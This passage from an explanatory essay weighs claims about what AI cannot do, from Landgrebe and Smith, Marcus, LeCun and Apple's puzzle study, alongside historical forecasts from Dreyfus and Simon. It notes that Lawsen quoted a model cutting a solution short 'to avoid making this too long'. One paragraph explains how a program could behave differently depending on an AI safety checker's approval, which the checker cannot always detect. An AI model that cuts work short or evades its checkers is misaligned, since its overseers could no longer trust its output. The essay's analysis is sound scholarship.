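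Their first two answers are good against anyone who thinks the principle makes AGI likely soon. The third proves too little, because a living person is also one path through an open world and cannot predict that world either, so a simulation that behaved like a person would be as intelligent as a person. The second answer also weakens their thesis, because they accept that a computer could run the brain's dynamics if anyone knew them. The obstacle is then what people can find out, and they have not shown that this has a mathematical limit.

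The five questions reveal other gaps. The situations AI systems meet do differ from their training data, often a great deal. The theory guarantees neither success nor failure after such a change, and a system may do well if the change is mild or if what it learned still applies. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic are enough to model it and show that the player should stop. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends on the claim that no useful model of real ones is possible.

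They also set a very high standard of success. Rapaport quotes their book's claims that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that takes over complex human tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. He asks whether human drivers meet that standard. A car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be useful even if it weren't perfect. He also notes that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding.

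The thesis covers every possible machine design, but the equations about training and use describe a model that learns once and then stays fixed. They apply much less to a system that keeps learning, runs experiments or checks its answers with other software. Landgrebe and Smith extend the claim to all of these systems because they do not think human beings can create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of learning algorithms, but that is a forecast and could be wrong.

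The comparison with humans causes the most difficulty for this argument. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But people also learn from a limited past and then meet new situations. If a mismatch between past and future rules out intelligence in machines, it should rule it out in people too, unless brains have some advantage. The brain is a physical system that copes with an open world even though nobody has written down a model of that world, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why no computer could do the same.

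### What would count against their claim

Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems cannot stay reliable through lasting changes in the situations they encounter, and that nobody can test this without developers tuning their systems to the test. They predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

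Taken literally, that prediction has already failed, because almost any long passage is new and language models respond sensibly to many of them. A fairer version would require a new kind of situation. For example, testers could have an AI system negotiate with strangers for a year, using events from after its training and changing the subject every month, and compare it with people who had the same briefing. If the system did as well as those people throughout, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. A failure would be consistent with both the thesis and the opposite view, since a later system might succeed.

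Much of the 2026 paper attacks the evidence from benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, whose faults OpenAI's audit had exposed. Landgrebe and Smith add that AI judges tend to favour long answers, and that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They write that faulty benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but do not show that machines cannot have it.

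They do not discuss machine-checked proofs, and most of these objections do not apply to such proofs. If nobody had proved a theorem before, its proof cannot have been in the training data, although parts of the idea may have been. A proof's length and confident wording do not affect whether Lean accepts it. If a developer trains a system to produce proofs that Lean accepts, those proofs will be correct, provided that the formal statement is the right one and the checker has no bug. Companies can still choose which successes to announce, so these proofs are better evidence that AI can do such work than of how often it succeeds.

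Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has strict rules and is therefore a logic system, and that they never denied machines could do well in such systems. This reply would be consistent with their earlier work, since they already drew the distinction in their 2023 book. But finding deep proofs was one of the most admired abilities of the human brain, and a machine has now helped to find one without anybody modelling the brain. If one such ability does not require a model of the whole complex system, they need to show why each of the others does.

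### A limit that does hold

No computer can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs do, except trivial ones that all programs share or all lack. So no program, including an LLM, can correctly decide for every other program whether it will ever delete a file or give a wrong answer.

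Panigrahy and Sharan apply the same idea to AI systems that people rely on. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that always replies and always gives the same reply to the same question. A programmer writes a program, P, that sends A the question "Does P stop?" If A replies "it stops", P runs for ever, and otherwise P stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot reply "it stops", because P would then run for ever. It therefore gives some other reply, and P stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this proof and conclude that P stops, but A can never report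 it. Training a new version of A to handle P does not help, because the programmer can write a new P about the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that behave randomly, and to checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

This argument avoids Lucas's mistake because it makes explicit the human's assumption that the machine is accurate. If the machine is inaccurate, the human's proof fails too. The theorem also gives people no general advantage. If we replace A with a careful person called Alice, and P does the opposite of what she says, her friends can know something about P that she cannot correctly say.

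Panigrahy and Sharan call their result a worst-case one and note that a system under this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The problem that defeats A is a program about A's own reply, and a tax calculation, a railway timetable or a theorem about prime numbers normally contains nothing like that. Program checkers can also be useful despite the limit. Lean normally accepts a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, only if it can verify that the computation ends or the user supplies a proof that it does. It therefore rejects some harmless definitions, but mathematicians have still built a very large library with it.

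Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference could become more common as ordinary software calls general-purpose AI systems. A program might then behave differently depending on whether an AI safety checker had approved it. The theorem means that an accurate checker must answer "don't know" for some harmless programs of this sort, so a company that runs only approved programs could not use them.

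## Checking a claim that rests on what current systems get wrong

Most claims that AI cannot do something rest on its mistakes, not on a proof. When a model fails a task, a critic might conclude that this model failed, that LLMs fail at such tasks, or that LLMs must fail at them. The claim about one model needs only a record of the attempt. The claim about LLMs in general needs failures by several leading models from different companies, on many versions of the task, under conditions that gave them a fair chance. The claim that LLMs must fail also needs a cause in the way LLMs work that more training, a bigger network or better software would not remove. A critic who has found such a cause should be able to predict which untried tasks LLMs will fail.

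### From one failure to a general claim

Forecasters should first check which model failed and when, because an old or small model is a poor guide to the best current one. They should then check how many attempts it made. A model that fails 25 times out of 25 could still have a true success rate as high as 11 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With ten failures out of ten, the rate could be as high as 26 per cent, and a single failure, such as a screenshot of one silly answer, is compatible with almost any rate.

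Whether a model fails also depends on the prompt, the tools and the limit on answer length. A model may fail when it has to write out thousands of steps as text but succeed when it can write and run a short program. A test should allow the program if the question is what a company could automate, but not if the question is what the network can do unaided.

Critics often leave out the comparison with people. If most people fail the same items under the same conditions, the failure doesn't show that machines lack something people have. Varying the difficulty also helps. A model probably lacks the ability if it fails even the easiest version, but if it fails only the long versions, it may have learned the method and still make mistakes in carrying it out.

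The last check is whether the next model fails too, preferably on new test items, since the old ones may be in its training data. A weakness that lasts through several generations of models is much better evidence of a flaw in the method than any single result.

### Marcus, LeCun and the octopus

Since 1998, Gary Marcus has explained neural networks' failures by arguing that they generalise well within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants heard made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" and then recognised the pattern in new syllables. The standard networks of the time could not do this. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he again argued that size alone would not make such networks reliable, and urged developers to combine them with symbolic programs.

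The argument is strongest as a warning that tests can mislead. A model that solves the small cases may seem to have learned the general rule when it has only learned to solve cases like those in its training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus called LLMs "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms" and thought the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI "truly remote". He still expected LLMs to be useful for coding and writing, and thought other kinds of neural network might eventually thrive, especially if they worked well with symbols.

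Companies seldom publish their training data, so it is hard to tell what lies outside it. A critic can explain a success by saying that the data must have contained something similar, and a failure by saying that it did not. The claim can be tested only if someone decides beforehand which items count as new. The successes of 2026 weaken Marcus's argument less than they seem to, because many of them combined an LLM with a symbolic program such as Lean, as he had recommended. They do count against anyone who took his criticism to mean that systems built around LLMs would soon stop improving.

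Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong material. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions, so it can test a plan before acting. Writers leave out most of what everyone knows from seeing and handling things, so text is a poor source for such a model. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than the largest LLMs have from text. He would rather train systems on video and have them predict the important features of what happens next, not every detail.

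This is a good reason to expect LLMs to be weaker at physical tasks than at written ones, but it does not show that predicting sequences can never produce a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal values, and when they altered those values, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. However, Othello has a small board and exact rules, unlike a physical setting such as a kitchen.

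Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguished form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, the link between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It makes convincing small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

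Bender and Koller typed a similar plea for help with a bear into GPT-2, which gave useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that LLMs have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus saw only two people's messages, and that good advice does not prove understanding. This is a fair defence of their claim about meaning, but it means the bear question no longer tests that claim, and without another test there is nothing to forecast. Their premise that models learn only from text has also become less accurate. They accepted that extra signals, such as pictures paired with text, could link text to meaning, and companies now train many models on images and on whether the models' code works.

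### When small errors multiply

LeCun also has a mathematical argument about length. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. His slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, give the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

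P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) considers a model with a 1 per cent error rate per step. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of completing 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps the model can complete with a given chance of success. LeCun accepted that training can reduce the error rate, but not that it can remove the problem.

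One mistake may also make the next more likely. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gives an example from chess. A model makes a blunder that no chess book would contain, then continues as if the move had been sound. This takes the game still further from anything in the training data, until the model's moves make no sense.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun's slides state that the formula assumes independent errors, and Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the formula also treats every error as permanent. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a model that averages one error per 100 steps.

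| Length of task | Independent, permanent errors | Model repairs 95 per cent of its errors | Half the tasks have no errors, half have 2 per cent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | 95% | 57% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 61% | 50% |

Developers can train models to correct their own errors. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training rewards those that end in a correct answer, including attempts in which the model made a mistake and then went back to fix it. The model therefore gets practice at finding and correcting mistakes. A proof checker or test program also helps by reporting which step failed. If some errors remain uncorrected, the success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but it may fall slowly enough for models to complete very long tasks.

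Real errors do not seem to be independent either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the independent-error formula fits the results of real models badly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs the earlier tokens add up, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

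a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at length 30, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. An independent-error curve that also passes through 63 per cent at length 100 would give 87 per cent at length 30 and 40 per cent at length 200. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore come from the gradual build-up of small errors, and need not mean that the model has met a problem it does not understand. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models they tested.

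Models have since completed tasks that the formula would make almost impossible at a 1 per cent error rate. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-5, working without tools, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If each step carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a permanent error, the chance of writing such a plan would be about one in 35 million. The plan was by far the longest in the study and solved a repetitive puzzle about lifts, so it is not typical. But on that task the model must have either had an error rate far below 1 per cent or corrected its own errors.

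In ordinary work, agents still fail more often on longer tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. If errors were independent and permanent, doubling the length would square the success rate, cutting it from 46 per cent to about 21. The actual fall was smaller, although researchers may choose different kinds of work for the longer tasks. LeCun's formula is most relevant when nobody notices a mistake in time or nobody can undo it, as when an agent sends money to the wrong account.

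### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published an experiment that many readers took as proof that LLMs cannot reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

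- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n coloured pieces change places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
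- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had no tools. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved fewer than 80 per cent of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. The models failed on other puzzles that needed far fewer moves, such as River Crossing with three pairs, which needs 11, and Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which needs 24.

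Shojaee and colleagues also found that as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and they only had to follow it. The researchers suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

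Lawsen (2025) soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It argued that the experiment had measured the ability to write out long answers more than reasoning. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model with 64,000 tokens runs out of space at 13 disks. Lawsen also quoted a model that stopped early "to avoid making this too long". And River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models as wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

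Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves them out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the models had also failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. The output limit cannot explain the main Hanoi result either, because eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40, whereas a model that stopped to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

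In his other test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models did this with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that using tools is no substitute for reasoning. Both sides have a point. The test refutes the claim that these models cannot produce a solution to a large Tower of Hanoi, but not the claim that they could not reliably write out the moves themselves.

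Later experiments separated some of the explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, to keep each answer short. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four people but often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and reports that no answer was cut short.

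Apple did not test people on the same puzzles. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but answered that we build computers to do long, tedious work reliably, and that AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. Such reliability is reasonable to want from a product, but lacking it is not evidence that a model cannot reason, because people who can reason also lose track during long sequences of moves. Iman Mirzadeh of Apple gave Marcus a better argument, that the models failed even when they were given the algorithm.

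That failure was avoidable. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a single error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for each move in a fresh context, and repeated each question until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of the others. If every vote has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in 100 million, and a run of a million moves then has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no errors. LeCun's formula is pessimistic partly because it assumes that errors are independent, but those are also the easiest errors to remove by voting.

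People had supplied the strategy and split up the task, so Meyerson's result concerns carrying out a procedure, not discovering one. *LEAD* (2026) examines execution in more detail, using tests on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Models write both the move and the resulting position, so graders can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded position.

Apple's experiment is good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in text, but poor evidence that LLMs must fail at them. This is because Shojaee and colleagues did not identify a cause that later systems would share, and a small model from the same period avoided the failure on their best-known puzzle when it was used in a different way.

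### Can LLMs plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench to test whether models can find a plan, which is harder than following one. The benchmark includes a version of the Blocks World puzzle. A later version of *PlanBench* (2022) reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the tests in that puzzle. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did far better than earlier models but was "still far from saturating" the benchmark. The paper treated o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so its progress did not strictly contradict the group's claim about LLMs. Many readers would have missed the distinction, since o1 is also a language model.

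Some later models did well on the same benchmark. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of the tasks on average across four PlanBench datasets, including some that disguise the names of objects and actions. GPT-5.4 did not match this on its own, and did much better with the planning method that the paper proposes.

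PlanBench's Blocks World tasks are fairly small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 with 30 minutes per task.

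To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with random characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231. It often recognised four of the eight domains despite the new names, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before. This is the kind of test required to check Marcus's argument, because Corrêa and colleagues decided in advance what would make the tasks unfamiliar. The best model did much better than a system that depended on familiar words would have.

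"LLMs cannot plan" was a fair summary of the models Kambhampati's group first tested, but it is false of the best models in 2026. Narrower claims remain true. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. It solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while the conventional program solved 31. LLMs also use far more computing power than conventional programs, can't guarantee that a plan is valid, and are still much worse at finding the shortest plan.

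### Failures that remain in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence of a failure concerns open-ended research, in which nobody can tell the system exactly what a good result looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments, and internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

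They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no signal would work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

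The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started over with a new approach. They could repair a faulty statistic or a crashed computer, but could not correct a bad choice of project, even after repeated warnings. LeCun's formula does not describe this limit on self-correction.

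Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, running with different software. It failed in much the same way, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while each Claude agent left more than half of its credit unused. A failure that recurs across companies and software is better evidence about current LLMs in general than a failure in two runs of one model.

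The evidence is still thin. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the question in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a bias they disclose. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them. The study could not test Anthropic's strongest model on equal terms, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research. The tests also came before GPT-6 Astra.

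Before seeing the results, the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered also expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they could not resolve. This did not happen, so even people who study these systems closely were too pessimistic about the engineering.

METR's researchers judged none of the models' test designs useful, which suggests the same weakness in research judgement. A forecaster in December 2026 can therefore reasonably say that no published test has shown an AI system doing original AI research at the level of a top conference from a question alone. A claim that LLMs must lack research judgement would have to identify a cause, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some of them blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked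 into an early belief or reasoned badly.

Critics can also still cite AI's weakness at learning from experience, though recent results make it less clear-cut. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they had learned. None improved. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Working out a new game within one session is easier than getting better at a hard game over many sessions, so Astra's scores do not refute the claim that AI fails to make lasting improvements. Having Astra play the same board game 30 times would test that claim more directly.

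## What the record of past denials, promises and forecasts shows

When neither a proof nor a model's failures settle a claim, a forecaster can look at how similar claims have fared. Ideally she would have a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in comparable past cases, but she usually finds quotations instead. Critics of the sceptics quote people who said that machines would never play good chess, and sceptics quote people who promised human-level machines by 1980. Several of the most popular quotations have the wrong date, leave out a qualification or are used to support a claim that the speaker never made.

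### Taube and Watanabe

In a 1960 letter, Mortimer Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy and ran a company that indexed documents, wrote of machines, "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football." He meant that machines do not "really" play. A player sees at a glance that a line of squares is empty, while a machine has to calculate it, and Taube argued that a "game" in the usual sense includes this kind of seeing. No chess result could refute that claim, since he did not deny that a machine could choose good moves. The sentence appears in lists of failed predictions because programs were beating amateurs at chess before the end of the decade. His argument is still poor, because a player blind from birth cannot see the board either and plainly plays chess.

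For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early forecasts to read them in context. He stopped reading Taube's 1961 book after four chapters. Taube relied on Gödel's theorem without explaining why it would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. Taube also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, but then admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

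The physicist Satosi Watanabe came closer to a prediction that later events could test. In a line quoted with the date 1974, he called pattern recognition an inductive process, and therefore not "mechanical sorting that the computer can perform without human aid". The line probably comes from *Paradigmatic Symbol* (Watanabe, 1974). Its abstract contrasts the abstract symbols that computers use with the particular examples that people think with. For a person, one dog can bring to mind a flexible range of dogs, without any rules about what counts as a dog.

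Computers now recognise faces, speech and dogs, so most people would call Watanabe wrong. He has a partial defence in the words "without human aid". He was known for a theorem that says, roughly, that any two different things share the same number of properties if every possible property counts equally, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is. A learner therefore has to favour some properties over others. Engineers build some of that preference into the design of today's neural networks, and people often label the training examples. But a network learns most of the features that separate dogs from cats by itself, and once trained it sorts new pictures without human help. A reader in 1974 would probably have taken Watanabe to be ruling that out.

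### Dreyfus, Mac Hack and the boundary

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the most famous early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular chess program in 35 moves in October 1960, and added: "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Both statements were about programs that existed at the time, but according to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, Dreyfus asserted that no computer program could defeat even a ten-year-old at chess.

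In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He was not a strong opponent, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) reports that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment, and that Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about the sentence, but the fact was out of date within two years. Mac Hack became the first program to play in human tournaments and receive a rating, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*.

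Dreyfus also made a prediction that the defence does not cover. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and said digital computers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers. He thought they could do very little with complex formal systems, such as chess and Go, and nothing with activities that depend on unstated context, such as ordinary language. Significant progress in those two areas, he argued, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He wrote that "the boundary is near", meaning the limit on what digital computers could do.

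Dreyfus argued that a chess program needs concepts such as "danger" to judge a position, but that a complete definition of danger is circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether a capture would reveal a check, who has the initiative and so on, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition short, the program will play crudely, but if she includes everything, it will loop forever and never move. People avoid the problem by making the idea only as precise as the decision requires. Dreyfus concluded that at some point the limits of such programs would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

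Crude definitions turned out to be good enough on a fast computer, because a rough definition of danger does less harm when the program can look far enough ahead to see whether it loses the piece. Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered computing capacity, and he quantified the difference between chess and checkers. With about 30 legal moves per position in chess and 7 in checkers, a program that looks n moves ahead has to consider 30ⁿ or 7ⁿ sequences. Looking six moves ahead in chess, counting each side's moves separately, means considering 729 million sequences. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, so it could have covered that many in under four seconds.

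Papert also put a dilemma to Dreyfus. If Mac Hack's decent tournament chess was not a significant development, then the "near" boundary lay beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves. If it was significant, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed in the case he discussed most, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere. This argument is hard to answer on chess. But Papert also claimed that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that AI was not stagnating at all, and Dreyfus has the better record on those claims.

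Dreyfus called machine translation the field's most unequivocal failure, after five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it. In 1966 an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and none in prospect, and the government cancelled funding for the work. Dreyfus also checked a claim of success that others had repeated. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. OpenAI's Kevin Weil made much the same mistake about the Erdős problems sixty years later.

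*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls Dreyfus's work "very prescient". He foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. The paper compares him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who gave the field its name and hoped for a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The organisers were the best experts available and Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing, so their predictions should have been more reliable, but his were. Muehlhauser also finds Dreyfus largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" to mean one that people had programmed with explicit rules and symbols.

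That reading is generous. The 1965 paper calls for non-digital machines, whereas the neural networks that now translate languages run on digital ones. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), a later edition of his book, makes the narrower claim that rule-based AI had reached a dead end, but not that it was impossible, since "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof". Dreyfus also welcomed neural networks as another way to get intelligent behaviour from computers. So a forecaster who had read him in 1965 as saying that rule-based programs would stall on language for decades would have done very well, but one who believed that digital computers were near their limit would have been wrong, first about chess and much later about translation.

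### From chess to Go

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, but wrote that programs might beat anyone at chess and that "they will not be exclusively chess programs". He thought they would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage. People often say Hofstadter predicted that no computer would beat the world chess champion, but his answer was a guess about what chess requires. He labelled it "Speculation", and later accepted that Deep Blue had refuted it.

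Garry Kasparov made the same assumption in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many AI enthusiasts of the 1950s and 1960s believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human thought. Sceptics therefore expected machines to fail at chess, while enthusiasts expected success at chess to lead to general intelligence. Both were wrong about how closely chess ability is tied to other abilities.

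After a computer beat the world champion at chess, attention moved to Go, in which a player typically has hundreds of legal moves. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Less than 19 years later, in March 2016, the AlphaGo program from the AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

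In the best-known late forecasts, champion-level computer Go was about a decade away, although in the popular retelling experts were calling it impossible until just before it happened. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years", and that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in *Superintelligence*, published the same year, by extending the recent rate of improvement. Both estimates were about eight years too long. At least one expert got the date right. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped to build Deep Blue, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a machine could reach champion level within ten years, but he wrongly expected it to use the kind of brute-force search that had worked for chess.

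Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that chess and Go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out". That is a good description of how a machine later mastered Go. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search to work through the details. But Dreyfus wrongly thought that a digital computer could supply only the counting.

### Promises that failed

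In November 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that by then a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most psychological theories would take the form of programs. Dreyfus listed all four predictions and suggested that the field meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality.

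Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, after 40 years. His theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. He was right that computers could do both, but they took about four times as long as he predicted. Critics still argue about the music prediction, and psychology did not develop as he expected.
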